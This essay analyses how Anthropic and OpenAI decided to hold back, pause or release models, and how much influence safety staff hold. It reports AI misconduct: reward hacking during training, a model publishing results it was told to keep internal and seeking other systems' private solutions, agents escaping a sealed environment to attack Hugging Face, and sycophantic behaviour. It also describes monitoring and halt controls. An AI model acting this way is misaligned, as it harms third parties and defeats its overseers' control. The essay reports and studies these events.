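| 9 November | Anthropic does not consider its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Counting expectations makes sense for safety, since benchmarks show a faster pace only after the research has been done, but it makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and forecasts were among the material it had redacted from METR's report.

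Anthropic probably made this change because of the evidence, since the same managers moved from "not yet" to "met" within three months as internal data and METR's analysis both supported that conclusion. Legal risk may explain the timing, because Anthropic was about to sell shares and a company can be sued for leaving a known risk out of a filing. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. METR's publication cannot fully explain the change, because Anthropic had already written "may imminently meet" three days earlier, though it must have known much of what METR would report.

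Declaring the threshold met also had far milder consequences for Anthropic than it once would have. By Karnofsky's account, until February, declaring that a model had reached AI R&D-5 would have required the company to pause or slow down unless it had security that it could not build quickly. The comparison is inexact because the old threshold concerned what a model could do, while the new one also counts the expected pace of research. Still, Anthropic dropped the requirement before reporting that the threshold had been met. Karnofsky would say that a better rule made this honesty possible, while a critic could argue that a company will admit to almost anything once the admission has no consequences.

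Under the current policy, the consequences are mostly more work for the company. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for misconduct by people or models, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' aims, and will report on its progress. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the 10 November filing, it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

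## What has made companies delay, stop or go ahead?

Karnofsky doubted that a written policy would make any frontier AI company pause significantly on its own. By the end of August 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their training, but only for weeks, and only after their models had broken into other people's computers. Companies sometimes held a model back because of test results, before anything so serious had happened. General warnings and testers' unease had much less effect.

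### Models held back before a serious accident

Anthropic had a working chatbot months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but did not release it. The company wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research. *Time* later reported that Amodei feared a release would set off a race. ChatGPT's launch set one off, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when the model was no longer so far ahead of what the public could already use.

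Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot in 2022 was probably the largest sacrifice among these cases of restraint, because the company lost the chance to be first in a huge market. Nobody knew then how big that market would be, so the sacrifice looks larger now than it did at the time. The decision was barely based on a technical safety argument, since it depended on a forecast of how rivals would behave and not on anything dangerous the chatbot could do.

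Tests mattered more in April 2026, when Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic described a "striking leap" in scores over its previous best model. The company worried mainly that attackers could use the model's skill at finding security flaws. On 7 April it also published an *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) about harm the model might do without a malicious user.

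No rule forced Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview over the risk of cyberattacks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that the company's policy has no capability threshold for them. Anthropic later found a way to sell such models widely. Its *System Card* (2026) for two September releases describes a single model in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has fewer. Restricting Mythos Preview cost Anthropic some sales, although serving a few partners takes less computing power than serving everyone.

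Anthropic had already slowed its own work in less visible ways, which it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February it threw away three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking (finding ways to score well without doing the task). In April it stopped changing its training environments (the tasks a model practises on, with their tools and scoring) for about a month because staff were producing new ones faster than they could check them. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems and reinstated them only once they were fixed.

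That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) mentions these moves alongside the pauses that followed incidents in July. But Anthropic says the effort began in early April and most teams had finished by early summer, so the July incidents cannot have caused it.

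OpenAI's staff lost access to an experimental model that was meant to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a mathematical conjecture. OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the model had misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not caught. The model published results on a public website although its instructions were to share them only internally, and it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem.

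OpenAI withdrew access to the model, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one alone. When it replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. The company disclosed all this on 20 July 2026, several weeks after restoring access, so the withdrawal probably happened in June or earlier. OpenAI gave up little by withdrawing access, because no customer was using the model.

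### Two versions of GPT-4o that went ahead

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

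OpenAI described a much longer process in a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. It said that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to versions of GPT-4o over several months. Both accounts can be true, because the *Post* was writing about OpenAI's own tests for catastrophic risks. The company's framework made a release depend on those tests.

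OpenAI published its assessment in August 2024 and rated the model's overall risk as medium, a level at which its rules allowed release. Rushing the tests therefore does not seem to have changed the decision. But OpenAI could not have known that when it set the launch date. If a bad result had come in the last few days, the company would have had to postpone or cancel a launch it was already preparing for.

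In the second case, which turned out worse, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in late April 2025 and the model began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company's standard tests had looked good, and a trial had suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and based its decision to release on the test and trial results. Users complained within days, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

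OpenAI decided to launch the model on evidence that people liked it. Testers had noticed a real fault but could not put a number on it. In a later review, OpenAI admitted that it had made the wrong call and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements looked good.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It paused some training that summer and more in September. Press reports give conflicting dates for both pauses, which makes it harder to tell what caused each one.

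| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| July | After the attack, OpenAI stops research runs in which models could run code or use tools with internet access |
| 4 August or earlier | A two-week pause in some reinforcement learning probably begins |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that a coming model, Astra, may have reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the two-week pause |
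| 28 August | It restarts a large training run that it had held back for longer |
| 1 September | It rates Astra as Critical and judges the safeguards good enough for release |
| 20 September | A research model gains limited internet access, and OpenAI halts training of its most capable models |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses that its agents behaved unexpectedly on government websites during the summer; news of the halt follows |
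| 1 October | Training resumes |

OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), refers to the two-week pause in the past tense, although Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported on 18 August that OpenAI "is pausing some model work". If the pause was over by 18 August, it must have begun by 4 August, before the company knew that Astra might be Critical. This is an inference because, as TechSpot pointed out, OpenAI never gave a starting date.

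OpenAI's statements differ on whether the attack on Hugging Face led to the pause. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the incident to harden its systems. The later statement is more specific and fits the dates better, which suggests that the attack did lead to the pause.

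A written threshold led OpenAI to pause some work on its Astra model within hours of an uncertain test result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for Critical models even during development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. It immediately paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios reported the news the same day in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

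OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays" but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing power for investigating the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The new monitoring is a bigger expense, since it uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The lost time may have hurt OpenAI more than these expenses, but it judged Astra ready for release only 25 days after announcing that the model might be Critical.

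OpenAI relied on tests for that decision too. It had built a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. These are large improvements, but OpenAI chose and ran the tests itself, and good behaviour in a simulation of the last accident is weak evidence that a model won't cause a different kind.

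Demand was strong after the launch. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power. Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with rival companies at about the same time. A company short of computing power loses less by pausing training because it can use some of the machines to serve customers, though nothing shows that OpenAI paused for that reason.

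On 20 September, a configuration error let an internal research model get onto the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says it halted training from that day until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* also links the halt to the incident.

KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, instead places the decision hours after the 25 September disclosure about government websites. If that is right, OpenAI kept training for five days after the escape, and bad publicity is a plausible reason for stopping. OpenAI's earlier date is more likely, because reporters could see only when the company announced the halt, but OpenAI also has an obvious reason to prefer that date. Training resumed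 about three weeks before Reuters reported it on 24 October.

During the halt, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star". Three days later it restarted training, before it had finished the framework meant to turn these practices into rules. It did add firmer controls, including a ban on live internet access during frontier training and a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

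### Why did Anthropic find no pause necessary?

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic published a Risk Report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company, citing recent security incidents, raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic still concluded that it did not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report.

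Anthropic also disclosed that it had no plans to release a stronger internal model, Model 2. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it had never intended to release. Its staff were using the model heavily for coding and generating data. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz suggested that Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, or too dangerous to sell. Only the second explanation would have much to do with safety.

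Anthropic and OpenAI differed less than they seemed to that week. On 31 August Anthropic revealed that it had also paused some training and testing. On 30 July it had disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computers in three security tests, and on 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute had reported another incident. Anthropic then stopped outside security tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused reinforcement learning in its riskier training environments for several weeks.

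Anthropic was describing changes made over the previous month, so some of that training had almost certainly stopped by the time it published the Risk Report. The two positions are compatible, because pausing some training environments is a much smaller step than pausing the most capable models altogether. But anyone comparing the companies in mid-August would have thought that only one had paused, when both had stopped part of their reinforcement learning.

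OpenAI paused more than Anthropic, and the difference between their incidents partly explains why. OpenAI's agents broke out of a supposedly sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face and four other services. In the cases Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, an outside tester's environment had been left connected to the internet by mistake, so the models didn't have to break out. That made Anthropic's containment failure less alarming, but the models' behavior is less reassuring, because they were willing to take harmful actions on real computers to complete a test.

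Differences in the companies' rules also matter. Astra's test results triggered a requirement in OpenAI's framework, but Anthropic's policy had no equivalent for cyberattacks. Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic's report left cyberattacks out of the main dangers it analysed. He also noted that the report covered events only up to 15 July, before Anthropic had disclosed any of its own incidents.

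Staff departures are a weaker explanation. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have followed without a pause. Managers may well have agreed, but nobody has produced a document or testimony showing that this influenced them. TechSpot suggested that a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders may have played a part. The Sanders post it reproduced is from 10 August, which is probably too late to have caused the training pause, but not too late to have affected how OpenAI announced it.

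Expected share listings explain even less, because both companies were preparing for one. A listing gives managers reason to avoid both delays that would hurt sales and accidents that would frighten investors. An outsider could use a planned listing to explain either a pause or the lack of one, unless they knew which worry was stronger at each company.

The incidents therefore best explain why both companies paused something. OpenAI's cyber threshold and the severity of its incidents best explain why it paused more. Much of the contrast in the headlines came from what each company chose to publish that week.

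Anthropic's conclusion also had a weakness that does not depend on the comparison. It applied only if the company followed its safeguards, and the same report disclosed that it had failed to do so for almost a year. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that programs meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse, but it had overlooked a large gap for eleven months, which gave it reason to doubt that its other safeguards were all working.

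Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The chief executive had not changed since August, but the evidence had, because Anthropic had declared twenty days earlier that it had met its threshold for faster AI progress. This suggests that an argument influenced the decision. However, Anthropic had also sold its shares that month and faced much more public pressure than in the summer.

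The pause does not cover internal use, which Anthropic itself considers riskier in some ways. Anthropic also gave up little at first, because it had introduced a new model only three weeks earlier. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. A long pause in releases would be a good test of that claim, because Anthropic would give up more with each new model its rivals released.

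### Did warnings change anything, or only incidents?

The table compares the main decisions. Companies usually announce such decisions in their own name, so the public often doesn't know who made them.

| Decision | Evidence at the time | Who decided, as far as is known | Main cost | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic keeps its first chatbot private, 2022 | A forecast that a release would start a race | Amodei, by press accounts | The chance to be first | ChatGPT started the race; Claude came out in March 2023 |
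| OpenAI launches GPT-4o, May 2024 | About a week of tests for catastrophic risks | OpenAI's leaders | Strain on the testers | Rated medium risk after the launch |
| OpenAI updates GPT-4o, April 2025 | Good measurements, uneasy testers | Not public | Embarrassment | Withdrawal began three days later |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Tests of its cyber skills | Not public | Wider sales | Later models sold with more safeguards |
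| OpenAI withdraws a long-running model, by about June 2026 | Misbehaviour in internal use | Not public | Little | Limited access restored with closer monitoring |
| OpenAI pauses some training, summer 2026 | The Hugging Face attack, then Astra's test results | OpenAI's leaders, whom its framework puts in charge | Weeks of delay and more monitoring | Astra released in September |
| Anthropic finds no general pause necessary, August 2026 | Its assessment of models up to 15 July | Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | None directly | It had paused some riskier training |
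| OpenAI halts frontier training, September 2026 | A research model's access to the internet | Not public | 11 days of training | Resumed under stricter controls |
| Anthropic pauses general releases, November 2026 | Safeguards at risk of falling behind progress | Announced by Amodei | Future sales | Too early to tell |

Problemistic search, in which managers look for a remedy after missing a target, fits OpenAI's conduct in 2026 well. Each remedy focused narrowly on the latest failure. When the long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI built better monitoring for that model. It later admitted that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and frontier training and had not covered every run in which models used tools. OpenAI extended monitoring to all security tests of its stronger models only after agents taking a security test attacked Hugging Face. It did not call for safety documents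 before every frontier training run until after September's escape.

Anthropic's search was too narrow in much the same way. Its security work in the spring covered training and its staff's use of agents, but by its own account it missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Its three July incidents happened in an evaluation environment of this kind.

*OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was already assuming its new models could be dangerous. The company was training them to respond safely to harmful requests and setting up an advisory group of security experts. These measures were mainly meant to stop people from misusing the models. They did not prevent OpenAI's own agents from attacking another company the following summer, when the danger came from inside OpenAI's research systems.

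Yet several decisions in 2026 came before any serious accident. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, discarded three days of its training and stopped changing training environments while it repaired them. In each case, staff had found something wrong or dangerous in a particular system the company was about to use, and had an obvious way to respond. OpenAI's reaction to Astra's test results had the same features, but it came so soon after the Hugging Face attack that nobody can tell how strictly the company would otherwise have applied its threshold.

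Cyert and March's problemistic search, which begins with a missed target, fits the Astra test result because OpenAI had set the threshold years earlier. It fits Mythos Preview less well, since Anthropic had set no cyber threshold for the model to cross, and the 2022 chatbot least well, since the chatbot had not failed at anything. Managers at these companies do sometimes look ahead, but they seem to do so more readily when deciding whether to sell a new model than when checking whether their existing precautions work.

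An incident at one company can also prompt another to investigate its own models. In July, Anthropic searched for unauthorised actions by its models because OpenAI had disclosed what its agents had done. Anthropic found three cases that its monitoring had missed and reported them on 30 July.

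## How much power do safety teams and other employees have?

Safety staff found several of the problems that led AI companies to hold back models in 2026, but executives decided what to do about them. Employees without formal authority can influence such decisions by controlling something the executives need, or by acting together, as OpenAI's staff did when they threatened to leave in November 2023. Safety staff seem to have the most influence when a launch can't go ahead until their work is done, or when they can point to a written rule. They have had much less influence when their argument depended on a danger several years away.

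### Where a team's power comes from

*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) argues that a department gains power by coping with an uncertainty that affects other departments, especially if nobody else can do it and much of the organisation's work depends on the result.

A safety team probably gains more power by helping the company cope with uncertainty than by pointing it out. If a team can say which safeguards would make a model safe enough to sell, it removes an uncertainty, and the sales team will want its help. That team will probably have more power than one that only tells executives "we can't rule out that this model is dangerous", even if the second team is right about a worse danger.

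Hickson's group tested the strategic contingencies theory of power on small breweries and packaging factories, whose departments were easy to compare. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson recalled that the results were clear. The evidence is weaker for organisations whose departments are harder to compare. In *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, Carol Saunders (1990) studied 54 administrators at five universities and found only partial support for a modified version of the theory.

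Money and equipment also bring power. Pfeffer and Salancik's 1974 study covered the budgets of 29 departments at the University of Illinois over 13 years. Powerful departments got more money than their workload, national rank and number of staff could fully explain. The more powerful a department was, the less its budget depended on how much teaching it did.

Department heads said that graduate students were the most valuable thing a department could bring to the university, and they ranked outside grants fourth out of seven. Yet outside funding best predicted a department's power. An AI company's leaders could likewise say sincerely that safety matters most while the teams that bring in revenue get the computing power.

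Pfeffer and Salancik also expected power to matter most for scarce resources. In the table, a lower scarcity rank means department heads thought the resource was scarcer. The correlations use the department heads' ratings of one another's power.

| Resource | Average scarcity rank | Correlation with power | Correlation after allowing for objective criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graduate fellowships | 2.45 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
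| Research grants | 3.20 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Appointments to a research centre | 3.89 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Summer fellowships for staff | 4.37 | 0.15 | −0.60 |

The raw correlations fit the prediction well, but they shrink a lot once the objective criteria are included. Some powerful departments therefore probably got more fellowships because they had a better claim to them.

*University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making* (Hills and Mahoney, 1978) found a similar effect of scarcity at the University of Minnesota. Extra money tended to follow workload in good years, but in lean years having an advisory board of outsiders helped a department most. If AI companies work the same way, a safety team will need powerful allies most when chips are scarce, and some of the most useful allies may be outside the company.

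### Leaving or speaking up

Employees who think their company is going wrong can leave or try to change it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice. Exit is simple, but managers learn little from it about what is wrong. They learn more from voice, though it takes effort and can be risky.

Leaving an organisation and pushing it to improve can work against each other. Hirschman noticed that when Nigeria's railways declined, the customers most likely to complain were the first to switch to lorries, so the railways lost the people who might have pushed them to improve. At an AI company, the researchers most worried about safety may also be the first to resign. But a threat to leave can make managers listen if the employees are hard to replace.

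Managers can also weaken voice by welcoming dissent but giving it little weight. Hirschman described an official doubter in President Johnson's administration whom colleagues heard out at intervals and then discounted. He supported his theory with examples like this one but did not test it, and he wrote more about customers, members and citizens than about employees.

### The promise to the Superalignment team

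In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

This promise was smaller and vaguer than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It then had to devote 20 units to the problem by July 2027, however much more it bought. At a steady 5 units a year, the work would have received about 4 units in its first ten months. But OpenAI could also have kept its promise by providing 1 unit a year for three years and 17 in the last, and the work would then have received less than 1 unit in those ten months. If the company used 300 units in the fourth year, a steady 5 units would be under 2% of that year's total.

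About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and let teams ask for more in between, but its leaders routinely turned down this team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but a shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

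Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. According to OODA Loop, he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time before reaching a "breaking point". In a parting message quoted by Goldman (2024), he told staff he was counting on them to change OpenAI's culture. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other research groups.

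Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, who had backed the attempt, never returned to work. Sources also told Kahn that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough political capital to win arguments over computing power. The scientific case for the team's work had not weakened that winter, which suggests that its access to computing power depended more on political support within the company than on that case.

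One source disagreed, saying the team had been short of computing power from the start. Other teams may also have been refused chips, since everyone wanted more. But the leaders had publicly given this team special priority and still turned it down, so teams without that priority had little reason to expect better.

Under Hickson's theory, the team was in a weak position from the start. It was working on an uncertainty that OpenAI expected to face years later, and no product had to wait for its results. A team that tests the next product is harder to ignore. Altman and Brockman responded to Leike by promising to focus more on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones.

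Moving safety researchers into other teams could increase their influence. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took this possibility seriously but agreed that critics had good reason to doubt the new structure would give safety enough priority. Researchers spread across the company see more of its decisions, but they answer to managers with other goals and no longer have their own budget.

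### A rule that outlasted the people who won it

OpenAI staff won an important argument over the first version of the company's Preparedness Framework in 2023. William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, describes the discussion in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He was disturbed that an early draft did not say whether the company would release a model it had rated as a Critical risk. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether OpenAI might sometimes want to release such a model. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to release High or Critical models unless the company could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted it.

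Many or all of the people who spoke up then left, as Hirschman would have expected. A revised version of the rule still applied when OpenAI released Astra in 2026. Employees can therefore keep some influence after they leave if they first get their demand into a written rule. This account relies largely on Saunders's memory, and other people may also have wanted the rule.

OpenAI did not do everything Saunders wanted. Its chief executive could still overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and the company did not adopt a plan for getting out of the race with other companies.

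### The price of criticism

Former employees could have explained what had gone wrong, but OpenAI's departure agreements barred them from criticising the company or even admitting that the ban existed. Kahn reports that anyone who broke the agreement, or refused to sign it, could lose vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Saunders says this equity could be worth millions of dollars.

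The news site Vox made the terms public in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the provision and had never taken back anyone's equity. OpenAI began to withdraw the terms, but Saunders points out that it did so only after they became public and people inside and outside the company had objected.

The ban could deter criticism even if OpenAI never enforced it. Suppose a former researcher has $2 million of equity and thinks there is a 5% chance of losing it for criticising the company. The expected cost of speaking is 0.05 × $2 million = $100,000, and the researcher may get nothing in return. Saunders also described how the terms could undermine formal oversight if OpenAI dismissed a dissenting member of the Safety Advisory Group and then used the member's equity to stop them from discussing the dispute with the public or the government.

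Public criticism from former staff before May 2024 is therefore a poor measure of how many disagreed. Someone who left quietly might have been content, tired or afraid of losing money.

Safety staff continued to leave after the terms changed. In August 2024 a former researcher estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Axios reported that by August 2026 the company had also recently lost Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist and former head of mission alignment; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics.

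These departures are clearer evidence of lost experience than of protest. People leave for better jobs, for family reasons or because they are exhausted. The company can hire replacements, but they need time to learn whom to persuade and which earlier promises they can cite.

### Did Anthropic's founding help safety advocates at OpenAI?

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues. Disagreements about safety were part of the reason, but Sutskever's later memo suggests that the two sides also disagreed about who should run OpenAI's research.

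Their departure probably weakened safety advocates inside OpenAI. The group that left included people who had helped build OpenAI's most important models, so executives had reasons besides safety to listen to them. According to Kahn, three years later only one member of the Superalignment team had enough standing to get it computing power. If Amodei and the others had stayed, the team might have had several such allies, but they could also have lost their dispute with Altman and Brockman and had no influence.

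Anthropic's founders could put a different kind of pressure on OpenAI from outside. Anthropic published its safety framework three months before OpenAI did. It also gave safety researchers another frontier company to work for, and Leike joined it soon after resigning from OpenAI. Having that alternative should give OpenAI's remaining researchers more bargaining power, because they can credibly threaten to leave. But it also makes leaving easier than staying to argue, and Hirschman thought that organisations could more easily resist their members' demands when members could easily leave.

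Anthropic also became a competitor, which gave OpenAI another reason to hurry. On balance, its founders seem to have exchanged the influence they had as OpenAI employees for influence as rivals. They can usually no longer object to a particular test or launch before it happens, because they learn about it afterwards.

### What responsible-AI staff can achieve

Interviews with people in less prominent jobs suggest that OpenAI's problems are common. Many technology companies employ "responsible AI" staff to work on issues such as bias and privacy. For a study published in 2021, Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people doing such work at 19 organisations. The interviewees often said that companies acted in response to outside pressure, especially bad publicity, and made no one clearly accountable.

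In 2023 Sanna Ali and colleagues identified three obstacles facing such workers. Product launches took priority, managers rewarded what they could measure, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on. As a result, workers often took a personal risk by raising a concern. The testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o in April 2025 faced the second obstacle, the emphasis on what could be measured.

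Another 2023 study, by David Widder and colleagues, surveyed 115 people about ethical concerns in software work and interviewed 21. Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns. Widder and colleagues concluded that workers needed collective power to act on ethical problems, as well as help noticing them.

All three studies relied on workers' accounts of their own employers, and people with frustrating experiences may have been more eager to take part. Most participants also worked on problems more familiar than an AI system escaping human control. Frontier companies have since given some safety staff a formal role in releases, which should help with the first obstacle. Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which staff defended by citing the company's published promises, are a good example of what such a role can achieve.

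### Letters, warnings and a resignation in 2026

Early in 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that they urged their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use their models for mass surveillance within the United States and for killing without human oversight. Anthropic had already refused. The letter also let employees of rival companies learn what the others thought. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes it as saying that the government's strategy worked only "if none of us know where the others stand".

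A larger letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on 28 July. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day, from people at companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

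This letter was weak evidence of employees' power over their employers. It did not ask any company to stop anything, and nobody threatened to resign. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes its aim as being able to slow development if that ever became necessary. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

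It is better evidence of a coalition, since a researcher who feared losing control of AI could sign beside an executive who wanted the government to slow rivals too. Employees can also safely sign a letter that their own chief executive has signed, so the number of names doesn't show how many would have signed one their managers opposed. The 2023 letter at OpenAI had fewer signatures but much more force, because almost all of the company's employees threatened to leave.

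In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on the first stage of training at Anthropic and OpenAI, and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself. Hubinger gave a similar warning but stayed at Anthropic. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that he said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

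Amodei called for an industry slowdown days after Coxon resigned. The timing alone doesn't show that the resignation prompted him, especially since he had already signed the July letter. Hubinger's case is better evidence of how much criticism Anthropic tolerates, because he publicly said the company lacked a plan for its most important problem and kept his job. But when he wrote that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, he was also quoting and supporting Amodei's essay, which takes less courage than opposing a launch Amodei wants.

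Employees were more critical when they spoke anonymously. On 24 November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

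OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that to improve security it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model. Six days later, Anthropic was reported to have paused general releases of new advanced models. Staff opinion may well have contributed, but the pause could also have been under discussion before anyone spoke to Mills. Two dozen people are enough to show that a serious dispute exists, but not to show what most of the companies' thousands of employees believe.

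### When safety staff are in charge

The companies' defenders can object that letters and resignations are a poor measure of how much power safety-minded staff have. Anthropic is run by people who left OpenAI partly over safety, and one of the two officers who clear a model is responsible for the safety policy. These leaders could decide to delay a training run without employees petitioning them. News coverage of resignations also overrepresents failed attempts at influence, because a safety researcher who persuades a colleague privately leaves no public trace.

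Some evidence supports this view. Anthropic's staff took faulty training environments out of use in April 2026. Outsiders learned of this only months later, from the company, and nobody is known to have resigned over it. OpenAI's Superalignment team also had a powerful leader, Ilya Sutskever, until he lost the fight over whether Sam Altman should remain CEO.

But leaders with a background in safety also have to pay for chips and keep up with rivals. Karnofsky, who worked on safety policy, was among those who pushed Anthropic to drop its promise to hold back dangerous models. Safety staff had influence over that decision and used it to remove a restriction that other safety advocates wanted to keep.

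William Saunders argues more generally that people who have spent years building a system and making it safe can't be relied on to think critically about its dangers. They know the system best, so excluding them would be foolish, but he would at least include someone without money or power at stake.

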